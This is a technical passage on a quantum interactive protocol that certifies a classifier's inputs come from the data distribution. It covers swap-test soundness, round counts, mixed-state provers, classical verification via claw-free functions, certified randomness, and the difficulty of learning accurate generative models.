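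Either test needs very accurate hardware. The pass rate has to reach 99.5% when η is 0.05, and an honest prover may have a pass rate of only 99.75% before any hardware errors. *Parallel Teleportation via AME(5,2) States on IBM Quantum Hardware* (2026) warns that errors in the swap-test circuit can affect the result. A CIFAR-10 image takes 24,576 bits, so its swap test needs 49,153 qubits and 24,576 controlled swaps. Keeping hardware failures below 0.25% of tests would require each controlled swap to spoil the test no more than about once in ten million times, even if C itself ran perfectly.

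### The generative model must produce clean quantum samples

An ordinary generative model is a program that turns a random seed into an output. Barooti and colleagues note that a quantum computer can run such a program if each random bit of the seed becomes a qubit in the state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2. Measuring the output then gives the right distribution, but the seed is still in the computer, entangled with the output, so the output by itself behaves like a randomly chosen string. An honest prover would therefore fail almost half the swap tests, even if the model's distribution were exactly D.

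The verifier would have to erase the seed without disturbing the output, and there may be no efficient way to do that. In *Adiabatic Quantum State Generation and Statistical Zero Knowledge*, Aharonov and Ta-Shma give the example of randomly relabelling the points of a graph. Sampling the relabelled graphs is easy, but when they wrote, nobody knew how to prepare the corresponding quantum sample efficiently. They proved that a method for converting every efficient sampler into one that prepares quantum samples would let quantum computers solve every problem in a large class called statistical zero knowledge. The class includes deciding whether two graphs are the same up to relabelling, and some approximation problems on lattices.

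Some generative models are easy to convert into quantum states. Grover and Rudolph, in *Creating superpositions that correspond to efficiently integrable probability distributions*, build the state one qubit at a time, rotating each new qubit according to the probability that the next bit is 1, given the bits so far. *The Problem with Grover-Rudolph State Preparation for Quantum Monte-Carlo* (2021) extends the method to several variables, provided the conditional probabilities can be computed efficiently. A model that generates an image bit by bit, with an explicit probability for each bit, meets this condition, but a network that turns noise into a whole image in one step generally doesn't. *A Quantum Path to Partial Differential Equations* (2026) notes that the method "does not make arbitrary classical data inexpensive to load". The reduction therefore needs a model that is accurate and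 has a suitable form.

### What acceptance guarantees

Barooti and colleagues first proved two properties of the protocol for a prover who sends the same pure state (one with definite amplitudes) in every round.

- **Completeness:** if D_C is within η of D, an honest prover who forwards |ψ_D⟩ passes with probability at least 1 − δ, and the stored inputs are independent samples from D.
- **Soundness:** if the verifier accepts a prover with probability at least 2/3, the stored inputs are independent samples from a distribution D^A whose distance from D_C is at most a constant times η.

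Both hold for small enough η. The soundness proof uses the fact that, with high probability, the measured pass rate is within η² of the true one. The verifier accepts only if the measured rate is at least 1 − 2η², so the true rate is then at least 1 − 3η², and the formula converts this into a limit on d_H.

If η is 0.05, the threshold is 0.995 and the true rate must be at least 0.9925. Setting ½(1 + (1 − d_H²)²) equal to 0.9925 gives d_H ≈ 0.087, so D^A is within about 0.087 of the model. Since the model is within 0.05 of D, the triangle inequality for Hellinger distance puts D^A within about 0.137 of D. For small η, the limits on the distances from D^A to the model and to D are about 1.7η and 2.7η. The limit given in the proof is looser, at 10η for the distance to the model, which would be 0.5 here.

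The condition about 2/3 is awkward because the verifier doesn't know how often a given prover would succeed. But the same proof shows that a prover whose distribution is more than 0.087 from the model passes with probability at most δ/2. An adversary may still try many times, so the verifier should make δ small compared with one over the expected number of attempts. This requires few extra rounds, because the number of rounds depends only on log(1/δ).

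### How many rounds does it take?

The theorem gives a number of rounds proportional to

(K/η²) · log(1/δ)

for collecting at least about K inputs. The proof as written doesn't support this figure. It relies on Hoeffding's inequality, in the form that the pass rate over k tests differs from the true rate by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−ε²k/2). Since the proof needs ε = η², k has to grow like 1/η⁴. For η = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, with half of δ set aside for this step, that makes about 1.4 million tests. *Distributed Quantum Information Processing* (2025) gives the same rate for swap tests in general: estimating the squared overlap to within ε takes a number of copies proportional to 1/ε².

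The stated figure is still correct because nearly all the tests pass. Hoeffding's inequality covers every possible pass rate, including 50%, where random fluctuations are largest. When failures are rare, their number fluctuates much less, which is why the 0% and 10% coins were much easier to tell apart than the 50% and 60% ones. Here an honest prover fails at most 0.25% of tests, the threshold is 0.5%, and a prover at the edge of the guarantee fails 0.75%. A Chernoff bound, which takes the low failure rate into account, shows that about 7,800 tests are enough, or roughly 20/η² in general. *On Limits on the Provable Consequences of Quantum Pseudorandomness* (2025) uses the same effect in a related test, where detecting a deviation of 1/T takes a number of swap tests proportional to T instead of T².

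A coin flip decides whether each state is tested or becomes an input, so 7,800 tests take about 15,600 states. An accepted run therefore yields about 7,800 inputs.

### Adding the classifier

The certificate alone doesn't prevent errors, because a cheating prover can still choose any D^A within the limit. The reduction therefore also needs the classifier f to tolerate distribution shift. If f has nearly the same risk under every distribution within 0.137 of D as under D itself, it also has nearly the same risk on any inputs the verifier accepts, however the prover produced them. The shift it has to tolerate is only a few times η.

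*Breaking a Classical Barrier for Classifying Arbitrary Test Examples* (Barooti, Głuch and Urbanke, 2023) combines both components in a single theorem for a verifier with no quantum computer. Suppose f's risk grows by at most a constant factor under every distribution within a constant times η^(1/4) of D. Then, with high probability, f's risk on accepted inputs is at most a constant times its standard risk, against every efficient quantum prover that never fails the protocol's consistency checks.

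Tolerating distribution shift differs from the original problem because attacks that perturb inputs typically cause a large shift, which the tests can detect. In the earlier bit-string example, the error set's probability rose from 1% to 50%. The Hellinger distance between a 1% event and a 50% event is 0.475, and the distance between the full distributions is at least as large. With η = 0.05, the altered distribution is at least 0.425 from the model. Even a prover who could prepare the altered distribution's quantum sample would pass at most 84% of the tests, far below the 99.5% threshold.

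Barooti and colleagues conclude that the distributions close to D in Hellinger distance form a smaller class than those an ordinary adversary can produce, though strictly neither class contains the other. A prover can move a small share of the probability to any inputs, however far away, which an adversary limited to small perturbations can't do. The classifier has to cope with this, and without special tolerance a shift of 0.137 in Hellinger distance could add up to 19 percentage points to its risk.

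### Provers who vary their states

*Theory of quantum system certification* (2020) treats the certification of quantum states as a check on a device that repeatedly prepares the same target state. Assuming identical states is reasonable for a device, but an adversarial prover might send different ones, such as mostly good states and a few bad ones. It might also send a mixed state, which behaves like a pure state picked at random from a list. The prover can do this by sending one part of a larger entangled system and keeping the rest.

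Barooti and colleagues extended soundness to each of these cases separately. If the prover varies pure states from round to round, the verifier returns one stored input at random, so the input's distribution is the average over the stored rounds. At η = 0.05, the 15,600 states yield only one input. If the prover sends the same mixed state every time, the verifier can keep all the inputs. In both cases, the proved bound on the distance between D^A and D_C grows from order η to order η^(1/4). Neither theorem covers a prover who entangles states from different rounds.

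The proof treats D^A as a mixture of distributions. The high pass rate implies that the distributions making up all but about 6η of the mixture are within Hellinger distance √η of the model, so the average distance is at most √η + 6η. To bound the distance from the whole mixture to the model, the proof converts to total variation distance and then back to Hellinger distance. Converting back takes a square root, which turns √η into η^(1/4).

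At η = 0.05, the argument shows only that D^A is within 0.86 of the model, which is nearly worthless because the maximum distance is 1. Getting back to 0.087 would require an η of about 0.00003, nearly 2,000 times smaller. The number of tests grows like 1/η², so it would rise to around 27 billion.

However, the loss comes from the proof and not from the protocol. *Query-Optimal and Sample-Optimal Quantum Algorithms for Estimating Fidelity to a Pure State* (2025) reviews how the swap test behaves when only one of the two states is pure. If ρ is the matrix that describes the prover's mixed state, the test passes with probability ½(1 + ⟨ψ_{D_C}|ρ|ψ_{D_C}⟩). Written out, the last term is

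Σₓ Σ_y √D_C(x) √D_C(y) ρ_xy.

The diagonal entries ρ_xx are the probabilities D^A(x), and the size of any entry ρ_xy is at most √(ρ_xx ρ_yy). The double sum is therefore at most

(Σₓ √(D_C(x) D^A(x)))² = (1 − d_H²)².

So a mixed state never passes more often than the pure quantum sample with the same probabilities, and the limit of 0.087 at η = 0.05 still holds. The limit also holds if the state varies from round to round, because the average state over the test rounds is a mixed state, and the coin makes the test rounds and the stored rounds interchangeable.

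For example, a prover could send perfect copies of the model's state in 98.5% of rounds and states containing only inputs the classifier gets wrong in the other 1.5%. If the model gives those inputs almost no probability, the bad states pass half the time, so the overall pass rate is 99.25%. The mixture is at distance 0.087 from the model, which is exactly the limit.

### The submitted input may not be the natural one

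The certificate covers only the distribution of the submitted inputs. Barooti and colleagues illustrate this limit with a self-driving car whose camera photographs a road that curves right. An adversary with access to the sensor replaces the picture with an independent sample from D, which happens to show a road that curves left. The classifier correctly reports a left curve, so the car turns the wrong way. No test of the distribution can detect the swap, because both pictures come from D.

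Under the 2021 definition of risk, this attack doesn't count as an error, because the classifier only has to label the submitted input correctly. A perturbation set, though arbitrary, would rule the attack out by requiring the submitted picture to be close to the original. A picture of a random road is still dangerous, even though the prover can't choose the replacement. The prover lacks that choice because passing the tests requires sending something close to a pure superposition, and the picture isn't determined until the verifier measures it.

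In the quantum model, even an honest prover has this problem. A real car is on one particular road, but the state |ψ_D⟩ is a superposition of all the pictures that D could produce, so it contains no particular road until the verifier measures it. The guarantee fits better where the verifier has to judge the submitted item itself. Barooti and colleagues mention detectors of explicit content, which adversaries try to get past with endless variations of an image. People will see the uploaded image, so there is no other input that it ought to match.

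For the car, Barooti and colleagues say only that further safeguards may be necessary to connect the samples to reality. One obvious safeguard is to compare the submitted picture with evidence the adversary doesn't control, such as a second camera, a map or the car's recent path. This check can be coarse, since it only has to detect that the road in the picture curves the wrong way. Alternatively, the camera could sign each picture cryptographically, which would stop an adversary from replacing it later. But a signature would also stop small changes to the picture after it leaves the camera, so the car would hardly need the protocol.

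## Why does the proof need quantum samples?

A protocol that certified ordinary strings, such as image files, would be far more useful than one for quantum states. Barooti and colleagues argue that such a protocol looks impossible even in the easiest case, where D is uniform over n-bit strings and both sides know it.

### Ordinary strings don't show how someone chose them

In this case an honest adversary sends uniformly random strings. If a dishonest adversary sends the string of n ones, the verifier has no grounds to reject it, because every string has probability 2^−n. Over many rounds the verifier can collect statistics and would notice a repeated string. But the number of rounds is usually polynomial in n, so the verifier sees a negligible share of the 2^n strings, while the classifier's error set usually contains a constant share of them. The adversary can therefore send a different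 error in every round.

The attack takes little skill. If the classifier has a standard risk of 1%, an adversary who knows the correct labels can draw random strings and forward only those the classifier gets wrong, about one in 100. If the error set looks to the verifier like a random 1% of all strings, the verifier sees distinct random strings until one repeats, which is also what an honest adversary would send. For n = 100, the first repeat comes after about 10^14 strings, which takes more than four years at a million strings per second.

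No general test does much better than counting repeats. The uniform distribution has the lowest chance of a repeat among all distributions on the same set, so too many repeats reveal a deviation. *Collision-based Testers are Optimal for Uniformity and Closeness* (2016) shows that this method can tell the uniform distribution on k outcomes from any distribution at total variation distance ε or more with a number of samples proportional to

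√k / ε².

*Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023) reviews Paninski's matching lower bound, which holds for all methods. For 100-bit strings, √k is 2^50, or about 10^15. The swap-test protocol needs about 7,800 tests at η = 0.05, however long the strings are.

The lower bound is for the worst case, and a verifier can do better if the errors follow a pattern it knows. In the earlier example where the classifier was wrong on strings with unusually few ones, counting the ones would expose the attack after a few strings. The classical argument therefore rules out a certificate that works against every adversary, but it doesn't rule out detecting particular attacks.

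### How can a device prove that it didn't choose its answer?

The verifier needs evidence that the string came from a random process and was not chosen by the adversary. A classical adversary can't supply this evidence. A randomised program is an ordinary program plus a list of coin flips, and for any test, there is at least one fixed list with which the program passes at least as often as it does on average. The adversary can build that list into its program and pass at least as often as before, without adding any randomness of its own to its messages. If the verifier supplied the randomness instead, it would be classifying strings that it had made up.

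The randomness in a quantum measurement doesn't come from a list of coin flips that someone could fix beforehand. Protocols for certified randomness use this to let an ordinary computer check that a quantum device's output is random, even if the device's maker is dishonest. Earlier protocols needed several devices that share entanglement and can't communicate. *A Cryptographic Test of Quantumness and Certifiable Randomness* (Brakerski, Christiano and colleagues, 2018) showed that one device is enough if it can't break a certain kind of cryptography.

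Their test uses a claw-free function h. Each value y of h comes from exactly two inputs, x and x′. Computing h is easy, but no efficient algorithm, classical or quantum, can find two inputs with the same value. Only the verifier has the secret key, called the trapdoor, that lets it compute both x and x′ from y.

1. The device sends a value y.
2. The verifier flips a coin and announces the result.
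3. On heads, the device must send an input whose value is y.
4. On tails, the device must send a string s, not all zeros, that has an even number of ones in the positions where x and x′ differ.

A quantum device can pass every time, apart from a negligible chance of an all-zeros answer. It computes h on a superposition of all inputs and measures only the value y, which leaves the state (|x⟩ + |x′⟩)/√2. On heads it measures this state and gets x or x′. On tails it applies a Hadamard gate to every qubit before measuring. If x is 010 and x′ is 111, which differ in the first and third positions, the result on tails is 000, 010, 101 or 111 with equal probability. Each has an even number of ones in those two positions.

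A classical device can pick x first and compute y from it. It then always passes on heads but has to guess on tails, so it passes about 75% of the time. If a classical program did much better, anyone could run it until it sends y, save its memory, ask for x, restore the memory and ask for s. This would give them both answers for the same y. Brakerski and colleagues constructed h so that no efficient algorithm can produce both with a probability noticeably above one half, assuming that it is hard to solve linear equations whose right-hand sides contain small random errors (the learning with errors problem). Saving and restoring the memory doesn't work on a quantum device, because measuring x destroys the superposition that it needs for s.

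The same reasoning shows that the device's answer on heads is random. Suppose a device nearly always passed on tails, but its answer on heads was already settled. Reading off that answer would not disturb the device's state, so the device could give x and then s as well, which we assume is infeasible. A device that reliably passes on tails must therefore give x or x′ on heads with nearly equal probability. *Efficient Certifiable Randomness from a Single Quantum Device* (2022) describes this as forcing the device to prepare the state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and measure it, which yields one random bit. Many rounds, with tails tests in a few chosen at random, yield a long random string. The assumption limits only the device's computing power, and the string is close to uniform even for an observer with unlimited computing power.

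Certified randomness almost solves the problem when D is uniform, because the verifier then wants random strings. Barooti and colleagues had to extend it to distributions that neither side knows exactly, so their protocol compares the prover's state with a generative model. These tests reject answers that were fixed in advance, so an honest prover who has only a stored photograph also fails them.

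### A verifier who can hold only a few qubits

To run the swap test, the verifier must operate on 2n + 1 qubits. In a second version of the protocol, the prover runs the test and the verifier checks the work. The verifier receives qubits one at a time and needs to hold only a fixed number of them. It measures each one directly or after a Hadamard gate.

You can check an ordinary calculation by writing out every line and spot-checking that neighbouring lines agree. Separate copies of a quantum computer's successive states don't allow this, because two large entangled states can differ even if every small group of qubits looks the same in both. Alexei Kitaev found a way round this in the late 1990s, which is to put all the stages into one superposition with a clock. If the generative model's circuit has T gates, the swap test adds n + 3 more, for a total of T′ = T + n + 3. The prover has to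 send the history state

(1/√(T′ + 1)) · Σₜ |t⟩|ξₜ⟩,

where |ξₜ⟩ is the state of the prover's computer after t gates and |t⟩ is the clock. For a calculation that applies one Hadamard gate to a qubit in state |0⟩, the history state is an equal superposition of "time 0, qubit |0⟩" and "time 1, qubit (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2".

The verifier can check a rule such as "stage 8 is stage 7 with the eighth gate applied" by measuring at most five qubits, which belong to the clock or take part in that gate. Other rules require the working qubits to start at 0 and the clock to show a valid time. Each broken rule adds a penalty, and the expected total penalty is called the state's energy. A perfect history state has energy 0. Barooti and colleagues show that a state with low enough energy is close to the history of a swap test on some state that the prover chose. Kitaev's original construction also penalises a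 wrong final answer, but Barooti and colleagues removed that penalty so that the verifier can measure how often the swap test passes.

In each round the verifier does one of three things at random:

- It measures the qubits in one randomly chosen rule, to estimate the energy.
- It reads the clock and, if the clock shows the last stage, records whether the swap test passed.
- It reads the clock and, if the clock shows the first stage, measures the prover's n qubits and stores the result as an input.

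The clock shows any given stage with probability only about 1/T′, so most rounds give the verifier no input. For a model with a million gates, which is small for an image generator, and CIFAR-10 images of 24,576 bits, the verifier gets one input from about every three million states, and each state has about 1.07 million qubits.

The energy estimate costs much more, because a tiny energy can hide a significant error somewhere in a long calculation. The theorem gives a number of rounds proportional to

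K · (n⁵ + n²T³ + T⁵) / η⁴ · log(1/δ)

for collecting about K inputs. With a million gates, T⁵ is 10^30, and the other two terms add less than a thousandth of that. For η = δ = 0.05 and K = 1, the formula gives about 5 × 10^35 rounds, with constants left out. At a billion rounds per second, this would take about a billion times the age of the universe.

The proof requires more rounds than the theorem states. It needs an estimate of the energy to within η²/(4T′³), and the lemma it relies on uses a number of rounds proportional to T′² divided by the square of that precision. The count therefore grows as T⁸, which for the million-gate model is about 10^18 times the count in the theorem. Both counts are upper bounds from one method of proof, so a better analysis could lower them. Even then, the theorem gives only the weak η^(1/4) bound from the mixed-state case, and it assumes the prover sends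 the same state in every round.

### A verifier with no quantum hardware

In the third version, the verifier is an ordinary computer and all messages are ordinary bits. The prover keeps the history state and reports measurement results, so the verifier has to stop it from inventing them. Barooti and colleagues adapt Urmila Mahadev's 2018 method for checking quantum computations from a classical computer. Her method also uses claw-free functions.

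The verifier sends one claw-free function for each qubit of the history state and keeps the trapdoors. The two inputs that share a value now always have different first bits, so they have the form (0, x₀) and (1, x₁). For a qubit in the state α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, the prover adds a uniform superposition of the remaining input bits, computes the function and measures its value y. This turns the qubit into

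α|0, x₀⟩ + β|1, x₁⟩.

Sending y commits the prover to this state. The verifier then chooses one of two measurements. For a direct measurement, the prover sends the input it finds, (0, x₀) or (1, x₁). The verifier checks that the function maps this input to y and takes the first bit as the result. For a Hadamard measurement, the prover sends a string s, as in the randomness test. The verifier computes both inputs with the trapdoor and uses them to decode the result from s. The prover can't decode the result, so it can't adjust its answer to suit the verifier.

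If the prover passes the checks, its reported results look as though it measured a single quantum state it had committed to. The verifier can therefore run the few-qubit protocol by sending instructions and reading replies. Mahadev's protocol only had to settle yes-or-no questions, but this one has to produce inputs with the right distribution. Barooti and colleagues warn that only direct measurements can do this, because their results match the committed state exactly. Hadamard results don't follow the right distribution in general, but they are good enough for estimating the energy.

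The main gap is in soundness, because the theorem covers only efficient quantum provers who pass the check on y with probability 1. Barooti and colleagues point out that no verifier can establish that a prover meets this condition. After k rounds without a failure, the verifier can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/k. Real quantum hardware makes errors, so even an honest prover wouldn't meet the condition. Barooti and colleagues expect that a second family of functions and Mahadev's argument reducing imperfect provers to perfect ones would close the gap, but they don't carry this out. The classical-verifier theorem in their 2023 paper has the same restriction.

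In that paper, Barooti and colleagues also calculate that the checks use up nearly all of an honest prover's quantum samples. The share that never becomes an input is 1 minus a quantity of order η⁴/poly(n, T), where poly(n, T) is a polynomial in the input length and the number of gates. They leave open whether this share could depend on the circuit's depth, which is the number of steps when gates run in parallel, instead of its total number of gates, and whether the prover could attach a proof to each sample, which would remove the need for interaction.

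### Does nature supply quantum samples?

All three versions assume that an honest prover receives |ψ_D⟩ from nature. No ordinary data source provides such a state. A camera measures light and stores bits, which leaves no superposition. Even if a camera could output a superposition of road pictures, any record elsewhere of which road it was, such as the driver's memory, would make the state behave like a single random picture. The state would then fail almost half the swap tests.

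The assumption comes from learning theory. In 1995, Bshouty and Jackson proposed a version of PAC learning in which the learner receives quantum samples that include the labels. Barooti and colleagues accept that their model is "not immediately applicable" to real-world situations. They hope someone will either embed real problems in a quantum framework or find classical algorithms that mimic the quantum ones. In their 2023 paper, they are less hopeful about classical algorithms, writing that imitating the approach doesn't seem feasible when nature does not provide superpositions.

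They also note that quantum samples could have made things worse, because a cheating prover can do more with them too. Complexity theorists faced a similar question about proofs from several provers who can't communicate. Letting these provers share entanglement helps honest ones prove more, but also gives cheating ones new ways to deceive. For a long time nobody knew whether the verifier could still check everything it could check before. It can, and entanglement greatly enlarges the set of statements that such provers can prove.

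Quantum samples help much less with learning than with certification. Salmon, Strelchuk and Gur (2023), in *Provable Advantage in Quantum PAC Learning*, start from a result by Arunachalam and de Wolf that, for general distributions, labelled quantum samples reduce the number of examples by at most a constant factor. Salmon and colleagues proved that a learner can do better if it can also run the circuit that generates the samples, both forwards and backwards. The number of runs it needs is then proportional to

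(1/√α) · (d + log(1/δ)) · log⁹(1/α)

for VC dimension d and standard risk α. The learner uses quantum search to find counterexamples to its current classifier, and the last two factors are the same as in Głuch and Urbanke's bound for learning from counterexamples. Because of the ninth power, the bound falls below the classical d/α only when α is below about 10^−38, with logarithms to base 2 and constants left out. Nature would also have to hand over its circuit, which is a stronger assumption than supplying quantum samples.

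Barooti and colleagues would like to find applications where the inputs are quantum. Quantum experiments could supply such inputs, but their data need not have the form |ψ_D⟩. In *Analysis of the sample complexity for PAC-learning functions defined over quantum states*, Pérez-Guijarro (2026) studies a model where each input is a quantum state, drawn at random, with a label. A finite VC dimension no longer guarantees that learning is possible in this model. Suppose the inputs are |0⟩, |1⟩, (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2, each with probability 25%. One rule labels the first two states 1 and the last two 0, and another rule does the reverse. An equal mixture of the first two states is physically identical to an equal mixture of the last two, so the examples look the same under both rules and no learner can tell which rule is correct.

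Another open question is whether a model other than ordinary or quantum PAC learning allows a similar reduction. Barooti and colleagues do not propose such a model, which would need ordinary inputs that carry some evidence of how they were generated.

They also ask for a converse, a reduction from certified randomness to adversarial robustness. If one exists, any solution to adversarial robustness would also certify randomness, so they suggest solving certified randomness first. Such a converse could hold only for some definitions of robustness. When the adversary must stay within a fixed perturbation set, classical learners can already be robust for many classes of classifiers. A converse covering that case would turn these learners into classical certificates of randomness, which the coin-flip argument rules out.

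## How hard is it to learn a good enough generative model?

The reduction needs a generative model whose distribution D_C is within Hellinger distance η of the true distribution D, over complete inputs. The verifier also has to know an upper bound on η, because the acceptance threshold depends on it. If the model is worse than the verifier assumes, the protocol rejects honest provers. A verifier who assumes η = 0.05 requires 99.5% of the swap tests to pass, but if the true distance is 0.1, an honest prover passes only 99.0%. The guarantee also weakens, since accepted inputs may then come from a distribution about 0.19 from D instead of 0.137.

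### Small errors add up over a long input

Suppose the inputs are strings of 1,000 independent fair bits, and the model gets each bit's probability slightly wrong. The overlap between the two distributions is the product of the overlaps for the individual bits. If the model's probability for a fair bit is off by e, the squared Hellinger distance for that bit is about e²/2. For n bits, as long as the total is small,

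d_H² ≈ n · e²/2.

With n = 1,000 and η = 0.05, e can be at most 0.0022, so the model has to get each bit's probability right to within about 0.2 percentage points.

| Error in each bit's probability | d_H over 1,000 bits |
|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 0.022 |
| 0.2 points | 0.045 |
| 1 point | 0.22 |
| 5 points | 0.85 |
| 10 points | 0.997 |

A learner that knows the bits are independent can estimate each probability by counting. With m examples, d_H² is about n/(8m) on average, so reaching η takes about n/(8η²) examples. For the 1,000 bits, that is 50,000 examples. A CIFAR-10 image has 24,576 bits, which would take 1.2 million examples even if the bits were independent. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. The bits of a photograph are far from independent, so a real model also has to learn the dependencies.

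Hellinger distance also penalises a model heavily for inputs it never produces. If a model leaves out inputs that have total probability w under D and is otherwise perfect, then d_H² = 1 − √(1 − w). Leaving out 0.5% of the probability gives a distance of 0.05, so an image model could reach the maximum allowed distance just by never producing one rare kind of scene.

Two distributions that share no inputs are at distance 1, however similar their inputs look. Suppose every colour value in images from D is even, and a model produces the same images with 1 added to every value. Nobody could see the difference, but an honest prover would pass only half the swap tests. Real data can follow exact rules like this because of checksums or file compression, for example. A model that merely ignores such rules is also far from D. If D is uniform over the strings that satisfy ten independent parity checks,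 and the model is uniform over all strings, the distance is 0.98.

### Can the verifier find out how accurate its model is?

People usually judge image models by sample quality, either by eye or with scores that compare statistics of generated and real images, but neither method bounds η. For example, a program that returns a random training image produces perfect samples, but its distance from D is close to 1 if D is spread over far more images than the training set contains.

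A test could catch that program by looking for copies. *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation* (Song, 2024) discusses distributions for which no efficient test works. A "Gaussian pancakes" distribution is an ordinary Gaussian in every direction except one secret direction, along which the points lie in thin, evenly spaced layers. Its total variation distance from the plain Gaussian can exceed 1/2, so its Hellinger distance can exceed 0.35. But under standard assumptions from lattice cryptography, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell samples of the two apart. As Song points out, a model that outputs Gaussian noise would pass every polynomial-time test run by someone who doesn't know the secret direction. So no score that a verifier can efficiently compute from ordinary samples bounds η for every D.

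Some models also report the probability of each input, which people use to compare models and sometimes to detect unusual inputs. The relevant measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(D‖D_C) = Σₓ D(x) log(D(x)/D_C(x)).

The divergence KL(D‖D_C) satisfies d_H² ≤ KL/2 with natural logarithms, so a small divergence would bound η. The average of −log D_C(x) on new data equals the entropy of D plus this divergence. Nobody knows the entropy of photographs, so the average can show which of two models is better, but not how far either is from D.

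The required precision is also far beyond normal practice. A KL divergence of 0.005 nats, or about 0.007 bits, for the whole input guarantees η = 0.05. Researchers usually report bits per colour value to two decimal places, and a difference of 0.01 bits per value adds up to 31 bits over a CIFAR-10 image.

The verifier could measure η directly if it had trusted quantum samples. Barooti and colleagues train the model on ordinary samples, but mention that the verifier could receive quantum samples during training instead. The verifier could then run swap tests between those samples and its own model. Each test would fail with probability about η², so a few thousand copies would be enough to check that η is around 0.05. This would work for the pancakes too, because the test measures the overlap itself.

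### How many examples does it take?

If D can be any distribution over K outcomes, the number of examples has to grow in proportion to K. *Learning discrete distributions with infinite support* (2020) restates the known result that, up to a constant, K/ε² examples are enough for the observed frequencies to be within total variation distance ε of D. Canonne's *A short note on learning discrete distributions* (2020) gives simple proofs of such standard facts. *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (2025) shows that if every estimated probability is within a factor of two of the true one, the KL divergence after m examples is at most of order (K + log(1/δ))/m, with probability 1 − δ. Since d_H² ≤ KL/2, about K/η² examples are then enough to get within Hellinger distance η.

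No method can learn every D with fewer than K/η² examples, up to a constant factor. Strings of n bits have 2^n possible values, so learning an arbitrary distribution over 100-bit strings would take about 5 × 10^32 examples at η = 0.05. Over an infinite set, no fixed number of examples is enough for every D. By contrast, the threshold learner described at the beginning needed 369 examples whatever D was.

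Learning therefore requires assumptions about D. Statisticians often assume that D has a smooth density. If the density in d dimensions has s bounded derivatives, the best achievable error after m examples shrinks like

m^(−s/(2s+d)).

Assuming one derivative of smoothness, reaching an error of 0.05 in d dimensions takes about 20^(d+2) examples, ignoring constants. That is 4 × 10^15 examples in ten dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values, the number of examples has about 4,000 digits. Smoothness alone is therefore too weak an assumption for images.

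If we make the much stronger assumption that D belongs to a known list of M distributions, a number of examples proportional to (log M)/ε² is enough to learn a distribution within total variation distance ε of D. This is encouraging for neural networks, because a generator with a million 16-bit weights can produce at most 2^16,000,000 distributions, and the natural logarithm of that is only about 11 million. But the method has to compare all the candidates, which is computationally infeasible.

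For infinite classes of distributions, people looked for decades for a counterpart of the VC dimension, a single number that determines how many examples it takes to learn a class. Lechner and Ben-David (2023), in *Impossibility of Characterizing Distribution Learning*, proved that none exists. Their construction uses distributions that give probability 1 − w to the number 0 and spread the remaining w evenly over an unknown subset of {1, …, n}. A learner allowed an error above w can ignore the subset and put all the probability on 0, but one that needs an error well below w has to learn the subset, which takes a number of examples proportional to n.

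They then combined infinitely many such classes, with w shrinking towards 0 and n growing. For any fixed error, only finitely many of the classes matter, so the combined class is learnable. But n can grow arbitrarily fast, so the number of examples needed can grow faster than any chosen function as the allowed error shrinks. This means no whole number d can determine a bound on the sample complexity. There would be one bounding function for each d, and one can always construct a function that eventually exceeds every function on such a list, then a learnable class that needs at least that many examples.

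Lechner and Ben-David also ruled out a broad family of tests for whether a class is learnable at all, those in which each condition can be shown to hold using finitely many members of the class. The reduction therefore has no general formula for how many samples it takes to reach a given η, and someone has to work it out for each class of models. Classification has a similar problem if the learner only has to succeed on a given family of distributions. The VC dimension works because ordinary learning theory requires success on every distribution.

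### How much computation does it take?

*On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1994) distinguishes between learning a generator, which turns random bits into samples from the distribution, and learning an evaluator, which computes a given string's probability.

If one-way functions exist, then provably no efficient algorithm can learn a generator for every distribution that a small circuit can produce. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and nearly all of cryptography depends on them. If they exist, so do pseudorandom functions, which an observer without the secret key can't tell from random ones. In the hard distribution, the first n bits are a uniformly random string x and the last n bits are f(x), where f is a pseudorandom function with an unknown key.

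A learner sees many pairs (x, f(x)) drawn from D, where f is a pseudorandom function. A good generator would output correct pairs that were not among the examples, and so would predict f on new inputs. This is infeasible for a pseudorandom function, so an efficient learner's generator produces new correct pairs with negligible probability. The pairs the learner has already seen make up almost none of D's probability. The generator's distribution therefore has negligible overlap with D, and the Hellinger distance between them is essentially 1, so an efficient learner cannot produce even a very crude model of D.

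That construction uses cryptographic circuits, but much simpler generators can also be hard to learn. *Learning (Very) Simple Generative Models Is Hard* (Chen, Li and Li, 2022) studies neural networks that turn d Gaussian random numbers into a sample. Each coordinate of the sample is a sum of about log d/log log d units, and each unit computes max(0, z) for a weighted sum z of the inputs. As in the pancakes, the samples look Gaussian except in one hidden direction, where their distribution is not Gaussian but has nearly the same low moments as a Gaussian. No statistical-query learner that makes polynomially many queries of reasonable precision can find a distribution close to that of the samples, whatever form its answer takes.

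Without the hidden layer, the problem becomes tractable. *Learning Distributions Generated by One-Layer ReLU Networks* (2019) gives an algorithm with a provable guarantee when each output is max(0, z), where z is a single weighted sum plus a non-negative constant. One step of the algorithm estimates the angles between the weight vectors. *Sample-Optimal and Efficient Learning of Tree Ising models* (2020) gives an efficient algorithm for distributions over bits whose direct dependencies form a tree. The algorithm uses as few examples as possible, up to a constant factor. The analysis bounds the squared Hellinger distance between whole distributions by a sum over small parts of them, much like the calculation for independent bits.

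Diffusion models, the basis of many image generators, seem to do far better than these hardness results suggest. They learn to reverse a process that gradually adds noise to the data. Reversing it requires the score at each noise level. The score is the gradient of the log density, and it points towards more probable inputs. Song builds on a 2023 theorem by Sitan Chen and others, which shows that if the score estimates are accurate on average, the model can sample from almost any distribution in polynomial time.

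This moves the difficulty to learning the scores. Song proved that accurate scores would let an efficient algorithm tell Gaussian pancakes from a plain Gaussian, so learning the scores is as hard as breaking the lattice assumption. The obstacle in this cryptographically hard case is computation, not data or network size. A polynomial number of examples is enough to find the secret direction by brute-force search, and common network architectures can represent the score. *DDPM Score Matching and Distribution Learning* (2025) similarly shows that good scores would yield good density estimates, so known hardness results for density estimation, including those for mixtures of Gaussians, also apply to learning scores.

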